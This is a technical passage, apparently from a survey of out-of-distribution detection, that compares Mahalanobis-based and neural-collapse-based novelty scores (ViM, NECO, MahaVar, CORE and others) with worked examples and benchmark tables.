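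Relative Mahalanobis distance cannot detect novel inputs that differ from known ones only in the coordinates the subtraction removes, however far away they are. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, this drawback seems small. The subtracted distance alone has an AUROC of 52.88%, so it contains little information about novelty, and removing it raised the overall AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

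### Gains before and after fine-tuning

The improvement was smaller for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 88.5% to 89.7%. With either dataset used for training, relative Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum softmax probability by less than a percentage point. The much larger gain in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results only brought the score level with that baseline.

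Ren and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on large datasets, with and without fine-tuning on the known classes. The next table gives the AUROC for plain and then relative Mahalanobis distance. CLINC contains requests to a chatbot, and the out-of-scope requests are the novel data. The genomics task uses short DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 novel classes of bacteria.

| Known and novel data | Network | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
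|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 67.2 → 79.9 | 94.4 → 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 84.9 → 89.7 | 99.9 → 98.8 |
| CLINC | BERT | 75.5 → 92.0 | 97.9 → 97.6 |
| Genomics | BERT | 48.5 → 60.4 | 55.9 → 72.0 |

Relative distance helped all the networks that had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, it was slightly worse than plain distance on everything except genomics. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling classes apart, which leaves less noise to subtract. Results for a third network, BiT, add little, because it gained 0.4 points after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and its published CIFAR-100 figures are identical before and after fine-tuning, which suggests a copying error.

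Genomics was the exception partly because plain Mahalanobis distance got worse as training went on. With a convolutional network trained from scratch, the AUROC of plain distance fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000. Meanwhile, the network's accuracy rose from 88.59% to 99.96% on the training sequences and from 82.20% to 85.71% on the test sequences. The AUROC of relative distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off, ending at 68.98%. Results were similar when BERT was fine-tuned, with the AUROC of plain distance peaking at 77.49% and then falling to 55.87%.

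Ren and colleagues don't explain the decline. The network may have kept pulling the training features towards their class means without doing the same for new sequences. The estimated variances would then be too small, so known and novel test sequences would both appear very far from every class. The widening gap between training and test accuracy fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly on these networks.

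### Choosing directions with knowledge of the novel data

Li and colleagues estimated how much Mahalanobis distance would improve if it used only the relevant directions. For each of four ImageNet networks and each novel dataset, they pooled the features of known and novel images and found the principal components, the directions in which the pooled features vary most. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to their linear oracle.

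Some of this gain may come from finding useful directions as well as discarding useless ones. If novel images form a large share of the pooled data, the difference between known and novel images is a major source of variation, and the first components tend to include it. Ren and colleagues tested a partial distance that took its directions from the known data alone and used novel images only to choose how many to keep. It gained about 5 points. The two experiments used different datasets and networks, so this is only a rough comparison.

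The best choice of components also depended on which novel data the detector had to find. Keeping 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved ViT-S/16's detection on that set but made it considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like therefore can't know which components to keep.

Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only known data. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that neither was noticeably better than plain Mahalanobis distance with the transformers, and in some cases they were worse. The number of classes may contribute. A thousand class means can differ in all 768 of ViT-B/16's feature dimensions, so the subtraction in relative Mahalanobis distance may not cancel any direction completely. This can't be the full explanation, because ResNet-18 has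 even fewer features and the ResNets benefited.

### Cases where low-variance directions carry the signal

In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the useful directions were those with the largest variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that the lower-variance directions were more useful for far-OOD inputs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers from SVHN as the novel data, the full Mahalanobis distance over 512 directions had an AUROC of 93.92%. Using only the 9 directions with the largest variance gave 88.09%, while using only the other 503 gave 94.05%.

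Those low-variance directions contributed almost nothing to classification. A related test split the features by their variance around the overall mean. A classifier using the first 9 directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while a classifier using only the remaining directions was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance works because it uses information that classification doesn't need. A version that ignored the classes did just as well, at 93.92%. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts this same kind of distance, which was close to chance with CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one.

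Results from other networks don't fit neatly with the simple rule these two studies could suggest, which is to use high-variance directions for near-OOD classes and low-variance ones for far-OOD inputs. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) measured the error rate of several transformers while adding directions from either end of the spectrum. Some came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT pretrained on the full ImageNet database but not fine-tuned did best with mainly low-variance directions.

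They also measured how much larger each term was, on average, for novel inputs. These differences were larger in many directions for one version of the BEiTv2 transformer than for another, but that version detected novel inputs no better. This is possible because a large average difference helps little if the terms also vary widely from image to image.

Janiak and colleagues published results for plain and relative Mahalanobis distance on 22 networks, with ImageNet as the known data. The next table summarises their results for the two near-OOD sets.

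| Novel data | Average FPR@95, plain | Average FPR@95, relative | Networks improved by relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 47.3% | 42.9% | 17 of 22 |
| SSB-Hard | 77.0% | 78.8% | 5 of 22 |

Relative distance improved detection on one near set but slightly worsened it on the other. Its effect also varied widely between networks. On NINCO, it cut the FPR@95 of an EVA-02 transformer fine-tuned on the full ImageNet database from 63.8% to 39.3%, but raised DINOv2's from 42.4% to 57.7%.

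Relative distance also cut the FPR@95 on NINCO from 64.1% to 45.1% for the ViT that relied on low-variance directions. It weakens directions where the class means differ little compared with the spread within each class. A direction with low variance within classes can still separate the class means well, so relative distance need not weaken it, even though Ren and colleagues blamed low-variance directions for the noise.

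Detector designers have drawn opposite conclusions about low-variance directions. *MaRS* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to residuals. In its tests on microscope images, novel images deviated more in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones, by a factor of 1.64 on average, relative to the normal variation in each direction. *MaRS* therefore keeps the full inverse-variance weighting. *ReMaD* (2026) treats the lowest-variance directions as noise that the weighting would magnify, and keeps only the highest-variance directions needed to cover 95% of the variance. A similar cut-off in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network could remove directions that help to detect house numbers.

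Janiak and colleagues also looked for properties of the known data that predict how well the distance will work. The best predictor was the number of directions in which features vary around a typical point, multiplied by how steeply the within-class eigenvalues fall on a logarithmic scale. Networks with a smaller product tended to detect novel inputs better. This could help someone choose between networks without any novel data, but it doesn't identify the directions that matter for a particular novel class.

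### Covariance estimates from few examples

The worked example so far has used the true variance in every direction. In practice, the detector estimates the covariance from $n$ training features. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) notes that this estimate becomes unstable unless $n$ is much larger than $D$, and has no inverse when $D$ exceeds $n$. Even when the inverse exists, the estimated variance is too small in some directions by chance, and the distance gives those directions too much weight.

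In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this with Gaussian data in 2,000 dimensions and novel points 8 standard deviations from the mean. They concluded that near-OOD inputs are indistinguishable from known ones when the training sample is small. They cite a statistic for the difference between known and novel distances, which rose from 39 with 5,000 samples to 154 with 50,000.

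However, this statistic also grows with the number of test points, which rose together with the number of training samples. If each group had $n$ points, dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives 0.55 and 0.69, which correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%. The same values follow from standard results on large random matrices, which add one factor to the earlier formula for a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations:

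$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{D}{n}}\;\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{D+\delta^2}}\right).$$

With the exact covariance, the AUROC would be 76%. Estimating the covariance from 5,000 samples lowers the AUROC by about 5 points, while the irrelevant directions lower it by 24. Estimation error matters much more when $n$ is close to $D$. In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, with 2,000 dimensions and 2,000 training points in all, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%.

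Their tests on real networks also suggest that sampling error isn't the main problem on CIFAR. They compared four distances on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The "diagonal" distance uses each feature's variance but ignores correlations between features. The table shows AUROCs.

| Known | Novel | Euclidean | Diagonal | Pooled covariance | One covariance per class |
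|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |

The pooled covariance uses 10 or 100 times as many images as a separate covariance for each class, so its estimate should be more stable. Yet it performed worst of the four on both near pairs, while Euclidean distance, which gives little weight to low-variance directions, performed best. We would expect this if those directions mostly added noise. However, only one network was trained on each training set, so the ranking could be specific to these two networks.

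Sampling error is a more serious problem when training data is scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned a RoBERTa language model to sort chatbot requests, using five examples per class. The model has 768 features, but one dataset, ROSTD, provided only 60 training examples. The AUROC was 84.98% when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 98.92% when they kept the same model but estimated the covariance from about 30,000. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

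The features could therefore separate the novel requests, and the problem was the covariance estimate. The larger number of examples may not fully explain the gain. The model had trained on the 60 examples for 45 epochs, so their features were probably packed more tightly than those of new requests. Nearly all of the 30,000 examples were new to the model, so they better showed how features vary in use.

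A designer with only 60 examples can use shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\,I .$$

This raises the smallest eigenvalues towards the average, so the matrix has an inverse and no direction gets an enormous weight. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In the table, the number of examples is five times the number of classes. The other columns give the AUROC.

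| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary estimate | Shrinkage | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

Shrinkage gained 24 points with 15 examples but less than 1 point with 750. With ten examples per class on CLINC150, it made no difference. The gain with small samples may not come only from a more accurate covariance estimate. As $\alpha$ grows, Mahalanobis distance approaches a scaled Euclidean distance, so shrinkage also reduces the influence of low-variance directions. Reducing their influence would help if they contained only noise, even if the covariance estimate were perfect, but would hurt if they contained the signal.

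More data doesn't help if some of it is unrepresentative. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) assumes that unusual training features can distort the covariance. If a few of them lie in the same direction as a novel class, they raise the estimated variance in that direction, which shortens the distance to the novel class. The method adjusts the covariance to counteract this.

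## Novel classes inside the span of the class means

A detector can also miss a novel class whose features differ from those of the known classes only in directions that the class means already span. A pickup truck has the cab of a car and the open bed of a truck, so a network trained on cars and trucks may give it a mixture of the two classes' features. Such a mixture lies in the class-mean subspace, so a score that measures only how far features fall outside this subspace does not mark the pickup as unusual.

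### The share of a feature inside the span

As before, let $p$ be the part of the centred feature inside the class-mean subspace and $r$ the residual. The share of the squared length that lies inside is

$$\rho = \frac{\|p\|^2}{\|p\|^2+\|r\|^2} .$$

Neural collapse moves the training features towards $\rho=1$, because they gather at the class means, which lie in the subspace.

If a novel feature pointed in a random direction, its average $\rho$ would be the dimension of the subspace divided by the number of features. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features, this is 9/512 (about 2%) with ten known classes and 99/512 (19%) with a hundred. For a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, it is 999/2,048 (49%). The class means of ViT-B can span all 768 of its dimensions, in which case every feature has $\rho=1$ and no residual. A test based on the residual therefore has a smaller residual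 to measure as the number of classes grows.

Novel images that resemble the training classes are probably harder still, because familiar parts tend to produce familiar combinations of features.

### Three classes in a plane

A small example shows what each score misses. Three class means of length 1 lie in a plane, 120° apart, with the global mean at the origin. Every feature also has length 1, so the squared distance between a feature and a class mean at an angle $\theta$ to it is $2-2\cos\theta$. The last column assumes that each logit is ten times the cosine between the feature and the class mean.

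| Input | Squared distances to the means | Variance of the distances | $\rho$ | Cosine with nearest mean | Log-sum-exp of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, at its class mean | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Novel, perpendicular to the plane | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Novel, in the plane, midway between two means | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Novel, in the plane, 20° from a mean | 0.12, 2.35, 3.53 | 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 9.4 |

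Every score in the table separates the perpendicular input from the known one. The inputs in the plane have the same $\rho$ and variance as the known input. The other scores still separate the midway input from the known one, but the input at 20° looks almost familiar. Known images also differ from their class means. One that lies 25° from its mean has a squared distance of 0.19 and a log-sum-exp of 9.1, so it looks less familiar than the novel input at 20°.

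### What ViM, NECO and NCI expect of a novel input

ViM gives an input a higher novelty score when its residual is larger or its logits are smaller. When the residual is zero, the score depends only on the log-sum-exp of the logits, so ViM ranks inputs as the energy score does. In the example, it can flag the midway input but not the one at 20°.

Kim and Yoon tuned the size of ViM's subspace on validation data, which gave 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a feature can lie outside the nine-dimensional span of the class means and still have no ViM residual. On CIFAR-100, the class means can span 99 dimensions. If they do, at least 35 of those dimensions lie outside ViM's subspace. The residual then includes differences between known classes, so known images can also have large residuals. This may be one reason ViM fell well below the softmax baseline when CIFAR-10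 was the novel data.

NECO, a 2024 detector also based on neural collapse, relies on the stronger assumption that novel features are orthogonal to the class means. It scores an input by the share of its feature's length that lies in the main directions of the training features. If those directions span the plane in the example, the score is $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 1 for both novel inputs in the plane, so NECO cannot detect even the midway input.

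Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue against orthogonality in *BootOOD* because realistic near-OOD inputs may lie between the directions of the known classes. Orthogonality on average would not be enough either. Two groups of novel features that point in opposite directions within the plane can average to zero, which is orthogonal to everything, even though each group lies entirely in the plane.

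Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, tested NECO with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC.

| Detector | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.8 | 88.3 | 80.4 |
| NECO | 74.0 | 69.4 | 95.7 |
| ViM | 87.8 | 87.1 | 96.8 |

NECO does very well on Textures but falls below the softmax baseline on NINCO, as expected if novel objects share feature directions with known ones. It does even worse on iNaturalist, which counts as a far set. ImageNet has few plant classes, so iNaturalist's plant photographs have little resemblance in meaning to the training classes, but their features still fell in the main directions. The test used one network and didn't measure $\rho$ directly.

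When the predicted class's weight vector lies along the class mean, the first term of NCI is

$$\frac{(h-\mu_G)^\top w_{\hat c}}{\|h-\mu_G\|_2} = \|w_{\hat c}\|\sqrt{\rho}\,\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and the class mean. A feature can thus lose points by leaving the span or by pointing away from the mean within it. NCI can detect the midway input, whose cosine is 0.5, but not the input at 20°, whose cosine is 0.94.

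In Kim and Yoon's tests, the tuned weight of NCI's length bonus was zero on both CIFAR datasets, so NCI used only the angle there. On ImageNet, they tried adding a threshold on feature length to NCI. With ResNet-50, this raised the AUROC on SSB-Hard from 66.4% to 71.4%, just below the softmax baseline. With the two transformers, it raised the AUROC by less than half a point. Length can therefore improve detection beyond what the angle achieves, but how much depends on the network.

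### MahaVar and the variance of the distances

The nearest class mean is only one of the distances a detector can compute. Kim and Yoon sorted the Mahalanobis distances from each image to all the class means. Known images had one small distance, followed by a sharp rise to a plateau. For OOD images the curve was flatter. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore adds the variance across classes to the nearest distance. With the sign turned so that higher means less familiar, its score is

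$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c[d_c(x)] ,$$

where $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ after scaling the feature vector to length 1, and $\alpha\ge 0$ sets the weight of the variance. With $\alpha=0$, this is Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++.

Kim and Yoon's theory uses Euclidean distance and assumes equally spaced class means of length $R$ that sum to zero. It leads to a simple formula for the variance:

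1. If $\hat h$ is the centred feature scaled to length 1, its squared distance to class mean $m_c$ is $1+R^2-2s_c$, where $s_c=\hat h^\top m_c$.
2. The term $1+R^2$ is the same for every class, so the variance of the distances is four times the variance of the $s_c$.
3. The $s_c$ sum to zero, so their variance is the average of $s_c^2$. Equal spacing makes this average $R^2\rho/(C-1)$.

The result is

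$$\mathrm{Var}_c\,\|\hat h-m_c\|^2 = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1} .$$

In the three-class example, this is $2\rho$. The variance depends only on how much of the feature lies in the span, not on its direction there. Adding the variance to the nearest distance amounts to adding a test of the residual.

The next table shows when this helps. It uses the same three classes, an image from a known class that lies far from its class mean, and two novel images that are equally far from their nearest class means.

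| Input | Nearest squared distance | Variance | Score with $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, in the plane, 50° from its mean | 0.71 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Novel, tilted 45° from a mean straight out of the plane | 0.59 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Novel, 45° from a mean within the plane | 0.59 | 2 | 0.19 |

The nearest distance alone ranks both novel images as more familiar than the known image. Adding the variance term corrects this error for the novel image outside the plane. No value of $\alpha$ corrects it for the novel image inside the plane, because the term subtracts the same amount from that image's score and the known image's score.

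The formula also explains two of Kim and Yoon's negative results. They tried replacing the variance with the sum of the distances to all the other classes, and tuning set the weight of this sum to zero. In the idealised geometry, all the distances always add up to $C(1+R^2)$, or 6 in the example, so the sum of the others adds no information to the nearest distance. They also tried computing the variance over only the nearest classes, but the variance measures $\rho$ only if it includes every class. With ResNet-50, tuning again set the weight to zero for up to 100 classes, and the clear gain came only with all 1,000.

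### A theorem that excludes the hard cases

Kim and Yoon prove that a known input has a strictly larger variance than an OOD input if the OOD input satisfies

$$\max_c |\hat h^\top m_c| < \frac{R(R-\epsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance of a known feature from its class mean. The length $R$ is at most 1, so the condition requires a cosine below $1/\sqrt{C-1}$ with every class mean. With ten classes, a novel feature must be at least 70.5° from every mean. With a thousand classes, it must be at least 88.2° from every one, which is nearly perpendicular.

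This leaves out most inputs that resemble a known class and every input in the span. The largest $s_c^2$ is at least the average, $R^2\rho/(C-1)$, so the condition can hold only if $\rho<(R-\epsilon)^2$, which is less than 1. Kim and Yoon show in an appendix that, under the same condition, the nearest distance already ranks the two inputs correctly. The theorem therefore guarantees a larger variance for known inputs only when the variance isn't needed to rank them.

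A corollary drops the condition on the novel input but adds the condition that the known inputs lie entirely in the span of the class means. The known inputs then have $\rho=1$, and no OOD input can have a larger variance. An OOD input has the same variance exactly when it also lies in the span, as the inputs in the plane do.

Kim and Yoon call this assumption an idealised limit. Real known images have some residual, so a novel image can have a larger $\rho$ than a particular known image, and the variance term then favours the novel one. They report that $\rho$ was higher on average for known images than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset where the feature dimension was at least the number of classes, but the two groups can still overlap heavily. Used alone, the variance term reached an AUROC of only 58% on both near sets for ImageNet, averaged over three networks.

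### Gains on near-OOD classes

The table compares Mahalanobis++ with MahaVar on near-OOD data. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after adding the variance.

| Known data | Network | First near set | Second near set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | SSB-Hard: 66.3 → 68.7 | NINCO: 83.1 → 84.4 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | SSB-Hard: 75.7 → 77.3 | NINCO: 86.4 → 88.8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | SSB-Hard: 72.5 → 73.1 | NINCO: 87.2 → 87.5 |
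| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100: 87.7 → 87.7 | Tiny ImageNet: 89.6 → 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: 77.0 → 76.4 | Tiny ImageNet: 82.8 → 83.5 |

On ImageNet, MahaVar's average gain is 1.5 points on SSB-Hard and 1.4 on NINCO. The gain is smallest with ViT-B, which Kim and Yoon attribute to its 768 features, too few for a thousand equally spaced class means. This explanation fits the theory, but it can't be confirmed by comparing only three networks that also differ in other ways. With ResNet-50, MahaVar still scores below the softmax baseline on SSB-Hard.

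On the CIFAR datasets, the variance helps detect images from Tiny ImageNet but not from the other CIFAR dataset. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation images from Tiny ImageNet, so the gain appears only on the kind of novel data used for tuning. They acknowledge that a designer will rarely have such examples and that the value of $\alpha$ matters. On ResNet-50's validation data, the AUROC fell from 92.8% at the best value to 89.3% when $\alpha$ was four times as large. Dividing the variance by the nearest distance avoids having to choose $\alpha$. With ResNet-50, this ratio reached an AUROC of 70.6% on SSB-Hard and 84.3% on NINCO, although no comparable theorem supports it.

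The gains are also uneven on far-OOD data. For a CIFAR-10 network, adding the variance lowered the AUROC on images of house numbers from 90.2% to 85.2%. If the formula for the variance holds approximately for these images, a large share of the features of many of them must lie in the span of the class means. Kim and Yoon also list their reliance on neural collapse as a limitation, since their analysis assumes a network near the end of training.

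MahaVar's implementation also differs from its theory in not subtracting the global mean before scaling. Subtracting the mean made little difference with the two transformers. With ResNet-50, it raised MahaVar's AUROC on SSB-Hard from 68.7% to 70.0% but lowered its AUROC on NINCO from 84.4% to 81.1%. ResNet-50's global mean has a length of 21.5, compared with about 2 for the transformers, so subtracting it changes the feature directions much more.

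### Residuals measured from one class

A detector that defines the residual differently can still get a signal from features inside the span. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) removes only the part of the feature that lies along the predicted class's weight vector. It then compares the direction of what remains with the average direction for training images of that class, puts this similarity and the energy score on the same scale, and adds them.

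For a novel input at 20° from a class mean in the three-class example, this residual has a length of $\sin 20°$, or 0.34, and lies in the plane, so ViM and NECO would score the input as familiar. The method can flag the input if real members of that class usually deviate from the mean in some other direction. *CORE* notes that the method depends on incomplete collapse, because fully collapsed features would have no variation around their class means to compare the residual with.

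The method averaged 84.9% AUROC over five combinations of network and training set, higher than the 16 other detectors compared. Mahalanobis++ averaged 83.6%. Each average combines near and far data, so the 1.3-point lead doesn't show that the method finds novel classes in the span.

*CORE* also argues that the two components of its score fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal parts of the feature. Orthogonal parts can still be statistically related, and the measured correlation between the two components was 0.30 to 0.40. A near-OOD image could easily resemble a class in both parts of the feature.

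### Whether tighter collapse helps

Further training may or may not help a distance score detect a novel class. Suppose known features lie within 25° of their class means and a novel class lies at 20°, so the score confuses the two. If training pulls the known features to within 10° and leaves the novel ones at 20°, the score can separate them, but not if training also pulls the novel features in to 6°. The outcome depends on how far the novel features move compared with the known ones, which can't be determined from measurements on the known classes alone.

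In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that tighter class clusters worsened detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss that makes the features of each class more compact. The detector fed a Mahalanobis distance and two other measures into a small network trained on noise and SVHN images. CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the detector's average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%.

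Peng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They compared ordinary training with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They state that contrastive networks often collapse more. The table combines the two comparisons. The ImageNet figures are for a nearest-neighbour detector.

| Known data | Novel data | Less compact features | More compact features |
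|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 dissimilar CIFAR-100 classes | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 97.2 | 95.4 |

NINCO is the only clearly near-OOD set in this table, and the more compact features do better on it by 5 points. Ray chose CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers and household items, which leaves out the novel classes most likely to lie in the span. The CenterLoss comparison also used a single random seed. Over five seeds, the average AUROC with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, not much smaller than the 1.2-point difference.

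The contrastive comparison has a different weakness, which is that contrastive training changes which features a network learns as well as how tightly they cluster. It may therefore have helped on NINCO for reasons unrelated to collapse. Ray cites a 2022 result with the same problem. Haas and colleagues found that scaling features to length 1 caused early collapse and improved detection, but scaling also removes differences in feature length, which can improve detection by itself.

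The effect may also depend on the score. In Ren and colleagues' genomics experiment, longer training made plain Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting novel bacteria but improved relative Mahalanobis distance. A better test would vary only the degree of collapse, measure it, and compare several scores on near and far data separately. One common measure of collapse is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})/C$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. It is small when the classes are compact relative to the distances between them.

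### Simple inputs and the residual

Peng and colleagues blame collapse for a failure on far-OOD data. They argue that collapse concentrates almost all feature variation in a few principal directions, which then dominate any distance, so a clear difference in the residual barely changes the distance. In a Wide ResNet, the leading directions had 28 times the variance of the rest for CIFAR-10 and 490 times for CIFAR-100.

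Their remedy splits each feature into its principal part and its residual, finds the nearest training features separately for each, and puts the two distances on a common scale before averaging them. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this cut the share of handwritten digits accepted as familiar from 31.3% with ordinary nearest neighbours to 2.3%. On a ResNet-18 the share fell from 83.5% to 54.9%, but on a DenseNet it rose from 1.6% to 5.5%. Training with many classes therefore does not always make a detector miss simple inputs.

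On the same Wide ResNet, the energy score accepted only 0.01% of the digits. This score is computed from the logits, which depend only on the part of the feature in the span of the weight vectors. The digits must therefore have differed from known images in that part, in direction or length, and not only in the residual.

Peng and colleagues also claim that existing detectors are good at spotting subtle differences in meaning. Their CIFAR experiments don't test this, because none of them uses the other CIFAR dataset as novel data. On ImageNet, the split raised the AUROC on NINCO from 86.1% to 89.1%, so some of NINCO's novelty lies in the residual. But it lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool classifiers, from 84.0% to 79.1%. Peng and colleagues' theorem that the error vanishes under full collapse assumes a fixed gap between known and novel scores, but a novel class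 in the principal subspace has no such gap in its residual.

### Training on mixtures of known classes

*BootOOD* trains the network to detect inputs that lie between the known classes. Once the features have begun to collapse, it creates artificial OOD features by mixing the features of two images from different classes, $h_{\text{ood}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$, with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. An auxiliary part of the network learns to place these mixtures closer to the global mean than real training features are. The mixtures can stay in the span of the class means because the method doesn't require them to be orthogonal to it.

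The mixtures are shorter than the known features even before this training. In the three-class example, an equal mixture of two class means has length 0.5, and a 3:1 mixture, which lies about 19° from the nearer mean, has length 0.66. A real novel image at the same angle could have a feature of length 1, which would be quite different from the artificial examples.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, *BootOOD* reports better detection than earlier methods that leave the classifier unchanged. This result supports training on inputs between classes, but it doesn't show that collapse was necessary, because the method changes the features after collapse has begun. For a novel class near one known mean, detection depends on whether the training also shortens the features of real images from that class.

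## Feature norms that do not separate similar classes

A detector could easily spot a novel image whose feature vector lies 20° from a class mean if that vector were half as long as those of known images. Such short vectors are common among images that look nothing like the training data, but novel images from classes similar to the training classes often have vectors as long as those of known images. Differences in length can also distort distance scores.

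### The familiarity hypothesis

Unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors because they contain few of the patterns the network has learned. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which a face-recognition network mapped ImageNet photographs to features that were concentrated together. The effect also occurs within one dataset. When Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of the other four had much shorter vectors on average.

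The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, holds that the maximum logit works as a novelty score mainly because it falls when familiar features are missing from the image, and hardly at all because the network detects something new. A novel object activates fewer of the features that have a positive weight for any known class, which lowers its logits and reduces the norm of its feature vector.

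The researchers first counted strong activations in a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Known images had about ten features with a value above 1, and novel images had about six.

They then tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a network on eight object classes, blurred the object in each known image and recorded which features changed. For 857 images from seven novel classes, they compared each feature's contribution to the logit with its average for known images. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and have a positive weight accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall, while all other features accounted for 1.3.

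Those object features also explained nearly all the variation in the score across the novel images. They contributed more to the score in the novel images that the detector scored as most familiar than in an average known image.

This analysis shows which features lower the logit in an ordinary classifier, but not whether a network trained differently could respond to novelty itself. The detector was also weak, with an AUROC of 67.1%. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC to 54.0%, as the hypothesis predicts, because a blurred object also lacks familiar features.

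In another test, the researchers trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes, then added 80 more classes to the training data. This raised the maximum logit's AUROC on ten novel classes from 75.7% to 88.6%. They had predicted an improvement because more classes should lead to more specific features, but the extra data could have helped for other reasons.

### A new dog breed and a piece of cloth

If the hypothesis is right, a novel class that shares most of its parts with a known class should be hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to confidently mistake such classes for known ones.

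The invented example below has five features and two known breeds, the Dalmatian and the German shepherd. The Dalmatian logit is the sum of the values for fur, muzzle, drooping ears and spots. The German shepherd logit is the sum of the values for fur and muzzle plus twice the value for upright ears.

| Image | Fur | Muzzle | Upright ears | Drooping ears | Spots | Length | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
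| Dalmatian, known | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5.6 | 11 |
| German shepherd, known | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 12 |
| Australian cattle dog, novel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Polka-dot cloth, novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

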